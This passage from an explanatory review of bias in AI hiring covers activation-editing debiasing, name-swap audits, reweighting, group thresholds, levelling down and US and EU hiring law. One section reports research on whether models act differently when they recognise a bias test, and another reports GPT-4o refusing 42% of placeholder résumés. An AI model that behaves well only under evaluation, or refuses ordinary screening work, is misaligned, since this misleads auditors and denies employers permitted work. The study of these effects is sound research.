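Suppose the two groups average 4 and 2 along *u*, so the midpoint is 3. An activation at 5 moves down to 3, and one at 0 moves up to 3. This happens at every token, including words that have nothing to do with race. Karvonen and Marks apply this adjustment for race and gender together. Hard debiasing set the component to zero instead. When Karvonen and Marks tried the equivalent, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

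The edit reduced the racial and gender gaps in the four open-weight models to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also had some drawbacks. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and the interview rates come from the realistic test.

| | MMLU score, before and after | Interview rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
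| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the last row. If a model had gaps of 12 points for both race and gender, and the edit made it treat everyone like the most favoured group, the average rate would rise by 12 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit therefore seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient overall, and an employer using it would have to interview a quarter more people. MMLU can't show whether the edited model still picks the best applicants, because it doesn't test judgement of résumés.

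The edit also doesn't meet LEACE's condition that both groups have the same average representation. Dividing by the standard deviations in step 2 tilts the direction away from the line between the two averages. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the edit leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8). A linear classifier could still use that difference to predict race. The experiments support the narrower claim that the models' decisions depended much less on race in the situations tested.

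Only someone with access to a model's internals can edit its activations. An employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude through the developer's service can't, though they can change the prompt and the résumé.

### The same résumé in Japan

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested the two options such an employer has. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 real American résumés to the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare.

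Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average. That is small, but it could decide which of two similar candidates ranks higher. The effect was largest for GPT-4o and not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B. It appeared for doctors and finance managers as well as nurses and secretaries, so the models were not simply matching women to stereotypically female jobs.

Telling the model to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the gap only to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost all of the gap. But the men's and women's résumés differed only in the name, so without it the prompts were identical and any remaining difference was noise, as Hoffstedde and colleagues acknowledge. The result shows that the software found the names, but it doesn't show that the software would hide gender in real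 résumés, where Parasurama and Sedoc found many other clues.

The placeholder also caused a new problem, because GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés that contained it.

### Why the direction varies

Other studies have found bias against women or Black applicants, including a 2024 test of résumé screening by Wilson and Caliskan. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the data from that test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists several more studies on each side, some of which used the same basic design.

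Differences between models are part of the explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2026 study by Gao, Jiang and Yan in which the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer models. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention a theory that human-feedback training overcorrects for bias against women, but they note that their study design can't establish the cause. The type of system may matter too. Wilson and Caliskan tested retrieval, which ranks résumés by how closely they match a job description, rather than asking a chatbot for a decision.

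The direction of the bias can also depend on the occupation. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment, published in November, with six models and 98 occupations. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the models disadvantaged women in some male-dominated occupations and favored them in some female-dominated ones. A study of one occupation could therefore find bias in either direction, and a study of many could find none on average. The Japanese results don't fit this pattern, so occupation probably isn't the whole explanation.

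*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and the direction of bias depended on how the prompt signalled the group. A test that uses names to signal a group may therefore not predict how a model will respond to dialects or colleges.

#### Ranking, rating and yes or no

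An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, applications that differed only in the name. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications.

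None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants in that test, a rate far enough from 0% and 100% for a larger gap to appear.

This is good evidence that these models pass the simple test, but it doesn't show that they would pass the realistic one, because the prompts were only a few sentences long and said nothing about the company. The commercial models Karvonen and Marks tested also had almost no gap until the prompts included details about the company.

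Models might also behave better when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models an open question about what a request had been for. The models described 89% of the rankings of identical applications as a test of bias. They never gave this answer for applications they had judged singly, so by this measure recognition doesn't explain the equal treatment in the yes-or-no test. But the measure depends on how the question is worded. When the question offered "a test of fairness" as one of several answers, the models chose it much more often, even for rankings that didn't compare groups.

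The order in which candidates are listed can also affect how a model ranks them. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained about 0.1 places, roughly twice the largest effect of any name, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Four open-weight models compared pairs of résumés, one of which was clearly stronger. When the stronger résumé came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time. If a test always lists the woman second, testers could easily mistake this effect for a preference for women, so they should run every comparison in both orders.

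Yes-or-no decisions can hide differences in how a model scores candidates. For one software job, Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 out of 100 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. If losing three qualifications doesn't change the decision, the effect of a name probably wouldn't show up in it either.

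Roy and colleagues also compared résumé scores under Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes with scores under other surnames, and found no significant difference overall. Some individual gaps were large, and one résumé scored 55 under one surname and 78 under another. But they picked these cases out afterwards from thousands of scores, and other gaps went the opposite way, so chance could explain them.

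### Is this "lipstick on a pig" again?

Hofmann and colleagues' results resemble those of Gonen and Goldberg. In both cases, a procedure improved results on the measure it targeted, but most of the old associations remained on a different test. Hard debiasing removed the gender direction but left "nurse" close to "receptionist". Human-feedback training changed what GPT-3.5 predicted about African Americans when the prompt mentioned them explicitly, but not what it predicted about someone who wrote "I be so happy". The parallel isn't exact, because hard debiasing guarantees a projection of zero, while human feedback may not remove even overt bias.

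Karvonen and Marks used the same names and the same measure in their simple and realistic tests. That measure, the gap in interview rates, was already close to what an applicant cares about. The simple test missed the bias because its prompts were too unlike the ones an employer would use. Replacing an upstream score with a downstream one would have exposed the problem with hard debiasing, but it would not have helped here.

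In both failures, information about group membership remained even though a simple test showed little bias. The language models could still tell which candidates were Black or female, but this hardly affected their decisions until the prompt included company details. An anti-bias instruction leaves that information available, whereas the activation edit removes some of it, which may be why the edit reduced bias more reliably when the prompt changed. Karvonen and Marks also derived the edit from invented scenarios and found that it worked on decisions about real résumés, a kind of test that Gonen and Goldberg's experiments did not apply to hard debiasing.

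Even a realistic prompt with swapped names can't predict who will get through a real screening system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, examined 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. Combining the results for all positions hid disparities in individual ones. Black applicants sent about 26% of their applications to positions where the algorithm's results disadvantaged them enough to count as adverse impact under US employment law.

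This disadvantage is the opposite of the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, but the two results don't contradict each other. The algorithms in the two studies may be quite different, and Bommasani and colleagues compared real groups of applicants, whose résumés differ in many ways besides the name. A screening model could favour a Black applicant over a white one with an otherwise identical résumé and still reject Black applicants more often, if it also relied on experience or credentials that fewer of them had.

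## Reducing the gap in the classifier's decisions

A developer who cares about a gap in true positive rates (TPRs) can work on that gap directly, without first debiasing a language model or erasing gender from its representations. The usual methods change the mix of training examples, add altered copies of them, penalise the gap during training, or give each group its own threshold. They require different knowledge about people:

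| Method | Needed for training or tuning | Needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or balancing | Everyone's group and correct label | Nothing extra |
| Counterfactual augmentation | A list of words to swap | Nothing extra |
| Penalty on the gap | Everyone's group and correct label | Nothing extra |
| Group-specific thresholds | Group and correct label for a sample | The person's group |

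Reweighting makes some examples count more than others. A standard weight for a person in group *a* with label *y* is

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

In the invented hospital, 52% of the biographies are of women and 20% are of surgeons, so if gender and occupation were unrelated, 10.4% would be of female surgeons. The actual share is 4%. Weighting therefore counts each female surgeon's biography 2.6 times and each male surgeon's 0.6 times, so that gender no longer helps predict who is a surgeon in the weighted data. Balancing does much the same by removing or repeating biographies.

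Steed and colleagues found that balancing barely changed the gaps on biographies without pronouns. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, got the same result with BERT. They then searched BERT's vocabulary for common words whose vectors lay close to "he" or "she", checked the words by hand and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the bias in every occupation. Parasurama and Sedoc had to delete tens of thousands of words from résumés before their gender classifier's accuracy fell close to chance, so it seems a gap can shrink long before gender becomes undetectable.

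A training penalty adds λ times a measure of the gap to the classifier's ordinary error, where λ is a number the developer chooses. A larger λ usually means a smaller gap and lower accuracy. Penalties can also lead to classifiers that are needlessly bad for some group. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) gives an example with employment data in which another classifier would serve that group better without hurting anyone else.

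### Closing the gap with thresholds

De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Of every 1,000 surgeons, 146 were women. Suppose a recruiter lists everyone whose "surgeon" score exceeds a threshold, and can set different thresholds for men and women. There are many ways to close the gap:

| | Female surgeons found | Male surgeons found | TPR gap (points) |
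|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 80 | 606 | 16.5 |
| Raise women's TPR to 71% | 104 | 606 | 0 |
| Lower men's TPR to 54.5% | 80 | 465 | 0 |
| Bring both to 65% | 95 | 555 | 0 |

Raising the women's rate adds false positives. If one in three of the women just below the threshold is a surgeon, finding 24 more surgeons also means mislabeling 48 women who have other jobs. Lowering the men's rate adds no false positives, but it misses 141 more male surgeons and finds no additional women. The TPR gap is the same under all three options, and so is the measure in De-Arteaga and colleagues' compounding theorem, the share of women among the surgeons found, which is 14.6%.

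In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. They argue that this is a normal result of researchers posing the problem as making the classifier as accurate as possible while keeping the groups equal. Accuracy falls least when a method changes the labels the classifier assigns with the least confidence, and both groups have some of those.

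The surgeons show how this works. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities and the original threshold is 0.5. Dropping a man who scores 0.51 costs almost no accuracy, because he is nearly as likely not to be a surgeon as to be one. If $n_w$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of female and male surgeons, the most accurate pair of thresholds that equalises the TPRs satisfies

$$n_w\,\frac{1-2t_w}{t_w}=n_m\,\frac{2t_m-1}{t_m}$$

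Each side of the equation is the number of correct labels lost per unit of change in that group's TPR. The right side is zero when the men's threshold $t_m$ is 0.5, so any fall in the women's threshold $t_w$ requires some rise in the men's. With 146 women and 854 men, a women's threshold of 0.3 requires a men's threshold of about 0.56. Most of the adjustment here raises the women's TPR, because changing the men's TPR by one point means changing far more labels. If the better-served group were the smaller one, lowering its TPR would close more of the gap.

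Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on census and credit data. Both toolkits closed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. Developers may not notice, because fairness reports often give only the difference between the groups.

### The case against levelling down, and the replies

The objection, which comes from philosophy, is that it is hard to see how a change could be an improvement if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the example of a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. A hospital could equalise the true positive rates by missing more cases among white patients, but no Black patient would be diagnosed sooner.

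Someone who values equality above everything else can accept that result, but few people hold such a strict view. A better reply is that some goods are scarce. A recruiter with a fixed number of interviews can't add 72 women to the list without removing 72 other people, some of whom may be male surgeons. Their loss then makes the women's gain possible, so it isn't levelling down in the objectionable sense. This reply doesn't apply to comment moderation, because publishing one harmless comment takes nothing away from the author of another. A site that deletes more harmless comments about straight people to match its record on gay people only does more harm.

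Levelling down can also remove an unjustified privilege, or serve as a protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone, in support of same-sex couples, while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could likewise limit a model's accuracy for the majority, so that a company can't profit from a model that works badly for everyone else. They contrast this case with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Both policies treated everyone the same, but by closing the pools, Jackson still told Black residents that white residents would rather go without than share. Defending levelling down as protest depends on its purpose, so the defence doesn't apply when a toolkit levels down to improve a score.

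Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires each group's rate to reach a set level instead of requiring the rates to match. On census data, this raised the rate at which a classifier selected women to match the rate for men, without lowering the latter. It reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did, and these results come from the training data, so the pattern could be less clear for new people.

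*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) objects that "levelling up" is not a single criterion, because it doesn't specify which rate should be above the minimum. The minimum itself is also open to dispute. With a minimum TPR of 65%, the surgeon classifier would have to find 15 more women but could keep a six-point gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a minimum for each group to prevent levelling down. For the surgeons, this works if the men's minimum is their present 71%. With a minimum of 60%, the men's rate could still fall by 11 points.

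### Swapping gender words before and after pre-training

In counterfactual augmentation, which doesn't use thresholds, the developer adds a copy of each training text with the gender words swapped and the same label. "She" then appears as often as "he" in texts about surgeons and in texts about everyone else, so the pronoun is no longer evidence of whether someone is a surgeon. The developer can do this upstream, in the text used for pre-training, or downstream, in the labelled examples for the task.

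Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues compared the two in *How Far Can It Go?* (2023). They fine-tuned BERT on online comments about women or men and on biographies from 14 occupations, the seven with the most women and the seven with the most men. They also swapped first names in the downstream copies. The table gives the gender gaps in percentage points.

| Swapped copies added | Biographies, TPR gap | Comments, false positive rate gap |
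|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 11.8 |
| Upstream | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Downstream | 12.2 | 6.5 |
| Both | 11.6 | 3.8 |

The combination did best on both tasks. For the biographies, the margins of error are two to three points, so the whole improvement could be due to chance. A second model, ALBERT, also had its smallest biography gap with the combination, which makes chance a little less likely. The improvement on comments is much larger than the margins of error, but the combination lowered accuracy by about two points on comments about men and by less on comments about women. With ALBERT, downstream swapping alone did slightly better on comments than the combination.

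The tasks probably differ because gender words are often the source of the problem in comments, while biographies contain many proxies for gender that swapping those words does not remove.

A classifier can also keep its TPR gap even when gender words barely affect its predictions, as Tokpo and colleagues found with SentDebias. Swapping the gender words in a test biography changed the probability of the correct occupation by 5.1 points on average without SentDebias and by 0.7 with it. The TPR gap fell only from 13.5 to 13.2.

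### Choosing the settings chooses the winner

Most of these methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as λ or the number of directions to erase. Researchers who compare methods have to pick one setting for each, and Han and colleagues found that the rule for picking it can determine which method looks best.

They tested four methods on the biographies, with four groups defined by gender and economic status. One was INLP. The others were forms of adversarial training, with a single adversary, several adversaries that have to differ from each other, or one that also receives the person's occupation. They scored each result by its distance from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness:

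$$d=\sqrt{(1-\text{accuracy})^2+(1-\text{fairness})^2}$$

where fairness is higher when the TPR gaps are smaller. An untreated classifier, with 82% accuracy and 58% fairness, has a distance of about 46 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Here are the distances under four of their seven rules, with the best in each row in bold.

| Setting chosen for | INLP | One adversary | Several adversaries | Adversary given occupation |
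|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each method comes out best under one of the rules. This can happen without any cheating, but a researcher who tries several rules and reports the most favorable one can make almost any of these methods look like the state of the art. Some of the margins are also small enough to be noise.

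Han and colleagues recommend comparing methods by the area under the whole trade-off curve instead of by one point on it. On that measure, the method with several adversaries did slightly better than the others, and INLP did clearly worst. Their partial version of the measure is more useful for a developer with a firm limit on accuracy, since it counts only the part of the curve within that limit.

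### When nobody recorded the group

Penalties and reweighting need to know who belongs to which group, and employers often don't have that information. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used names instead. They turned each person's first and last names into word vectors, averaged the two, and sorted the results into 12 clusters. Some clusters contained mostly women's names and others mostly Asian names, though nobody had labelled them. For each occupation *c*, the penalty is

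$$l_c=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{u,v}\left(\bar p_{c,u}-\bar p_{c,v}\right)^2$$

where *k* is the number of clusters and $\bar p_{c,u}$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct occupation for people in cluster *u*. If surgeons with names like Nancy get lower "surgeon" scores than surgeons with names like Robert, the penalty rises. The classifier never receives the names as input, so an employer doesn't need them to use it.

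On the biographies, the penalty reduced the root mean square TPR gap between women and men from 0.173 to 0.165, and the largest gap in any occupation from 51.1 to 48.6 points. It reduced the gap between white and non-white people from 0.051 to 0.047. Accuracy barely fell. Deleting first names and pronouns, without the penalty, reduced the gender gap far more, to 0.111. Doing both lowered it only slightly further, to 0.107.

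Part of the problem is overfitting. With a stronger penalty on the deleted text, the gap was 0.05 on the training biographies but 0.112 on new ones. Romanov and colleagues had more success with census data, where a variant of the penalty cut the gap in predicting high incomes from 0.299 to 0.163. But that dataset has no names, so they generated some from each person's recorded race and gender, which made the names a more reliable clue to both than real names are.

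Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, used what people write about themselves. Their task was to predict whether readers would find an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, helpful. Many users have a profile with a short "About Me" text. If $x_i$ represents an answer and $h_i$ its author's profile, the method computes

$$\Omega=\frac1n\sum_i x_i h_i^\top$$

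which records how features of the answers vary with features of the profiles. It then finds the 50 directions in the answers that vary most with the profiles and removes them. A single erasure can therefore reduce several biases at once.

The results, averaged over three models, were often as good as those from erasure with the real labels. On Stack Overflow, the programming site, the gap between users from different countries fell from 11.5 points to 2.0, compared with a fall to 3.4 when the method used country labels. Accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%. Removing 50 random directions had little effect, so the profiles supplied useful information. But the method removed fewer directions when it used labels, which may explain part of the difference between the two versions.

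The results for gender were weak. The gap shrank by at most 1.4 points on three of the sites and grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points on Stack Overflow. The gender labels were not very reliable, because Shao and colleagues derived them by matching display names to records of babies born in England and Wales since 1996.

Both methods can train without group labels, but checking whether the training worked still requires them. A company without these labels could apply either method and never learn whether it had reduced a gap or widened one.

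### The four-fifths rule

In US employment law, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, measure unequal outcomes by comparing selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who pass. A rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and smaller differences can matter if they are statistically significant. An employer can defend a low ratio by showing that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business.

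The ratio is a relaxed form of demographic parity, so it depends on who applies. If everyone in the invented hospital applied for a surgeon's job, even a perfect classifier would have a ratio of 0.23. If only surgeons applied, the selection rates would be the TPRs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier would have a ratio of 54.5 / 71 = 0.77, just below the rule's threshold. Lowering the men's rate to 54.5% would raise the ratio to 1, so levelling down can satisfy this rule too.

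It also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose the scores of male and female surgeons follow bell curves of the same width, placed so that the original threshold gives the observed rates. Moving a single threshold for everyone has these effects:

| Threshold | Men selected | Women selected | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 10% | 10 | 0.50 |
| Original | 71% | 54.5% | 16.5 | 0.77 |
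| Lenient | 84% | 71% | 13 | 0.85 |

The same scores pass the rule at one threshold and fail badly at another. The strict threshold has the smallest gap and the worst ratio, so a vendor could choose whichever measure looked better.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, applied the ratio to about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, after removing names and other personal details. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.997 for gender but 0.774 for race. Native American candidates had the lowest rate and Asian candidates the highest. When the researchers combined race and gender, all nine language models fell below 0.8, while their own company's hiring product scored 0.906. They had an obvious interest in that result, and the language models are now old. GPT-4o's 0.774 has a margin of error of 0.071, so the true ratio may not be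 below 0.8. Such ratios are unstable when groups are small, and picking the lowest of many groups makes a low ratio more likely.

### New York City's audits

New York City requires employers to publish ratios of this kind. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, Local Law 144 bars an employer from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. Enforcement began in July 2023.

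For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer who interviews only the top tenth could therefore publish a much better ratio than the one its applicants face. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit under other laws.

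Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the 32 companies they reviewed, where the city had found one. The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

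### Federal law and separate thresholds

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment practices that have an unjustified disparate impact, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that this covers AI screening tools. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Neither step repeals Title VII, so applicants can still sue.

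Evidence may become harder to get. The EEOC also voted to propose that employers no longer have to report their workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Those reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't be used to measure a classifier's TPR gap, but outsiders can use them to decide which employers to examine.

Title VII also limits the remedies. Since 1991, section 703(l) has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for adjustments meant to reduce a gap. A résumé classifier may not count as a "test" under this section, but an employer who gave women a lower threshold would be taking a serious legal risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues enforce their minimum rates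 with a separate adjustment for each group, which would carry the same risk.

The lawful options are weaker. An employer can lower the threshold for everyone, which in the bell-curve example finds more surgeons of both genders but leaves a gap of 13 points. It can also use methods that don't require the applicant's group to make a decision. Romanov and colleagues designed their method partly for that reason, though they warn that anti-discrimination law can limit the use of protected attributes even to reduce bias. Section 703(l) covers only employment, so it doesn't stop a site from setting different thresholds for comments that mention different groups.

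### Sensitive data in the European Union

In the EU, data protection law can be an obstacle to measuring the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about race, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover gender, so an employer can check for a gender gap under the ordinary rules but needs an exception to check for a racial one.

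The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes tools for filtering job applications. Article 10(5) lets them process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this permission to other AI systems, so developers should check the text currently in force. Under the 2024 wording, an ordinary comment classifier is not a high-risk system, so a site that wanted to record its users' ethnicity to test one would need another legal basis.
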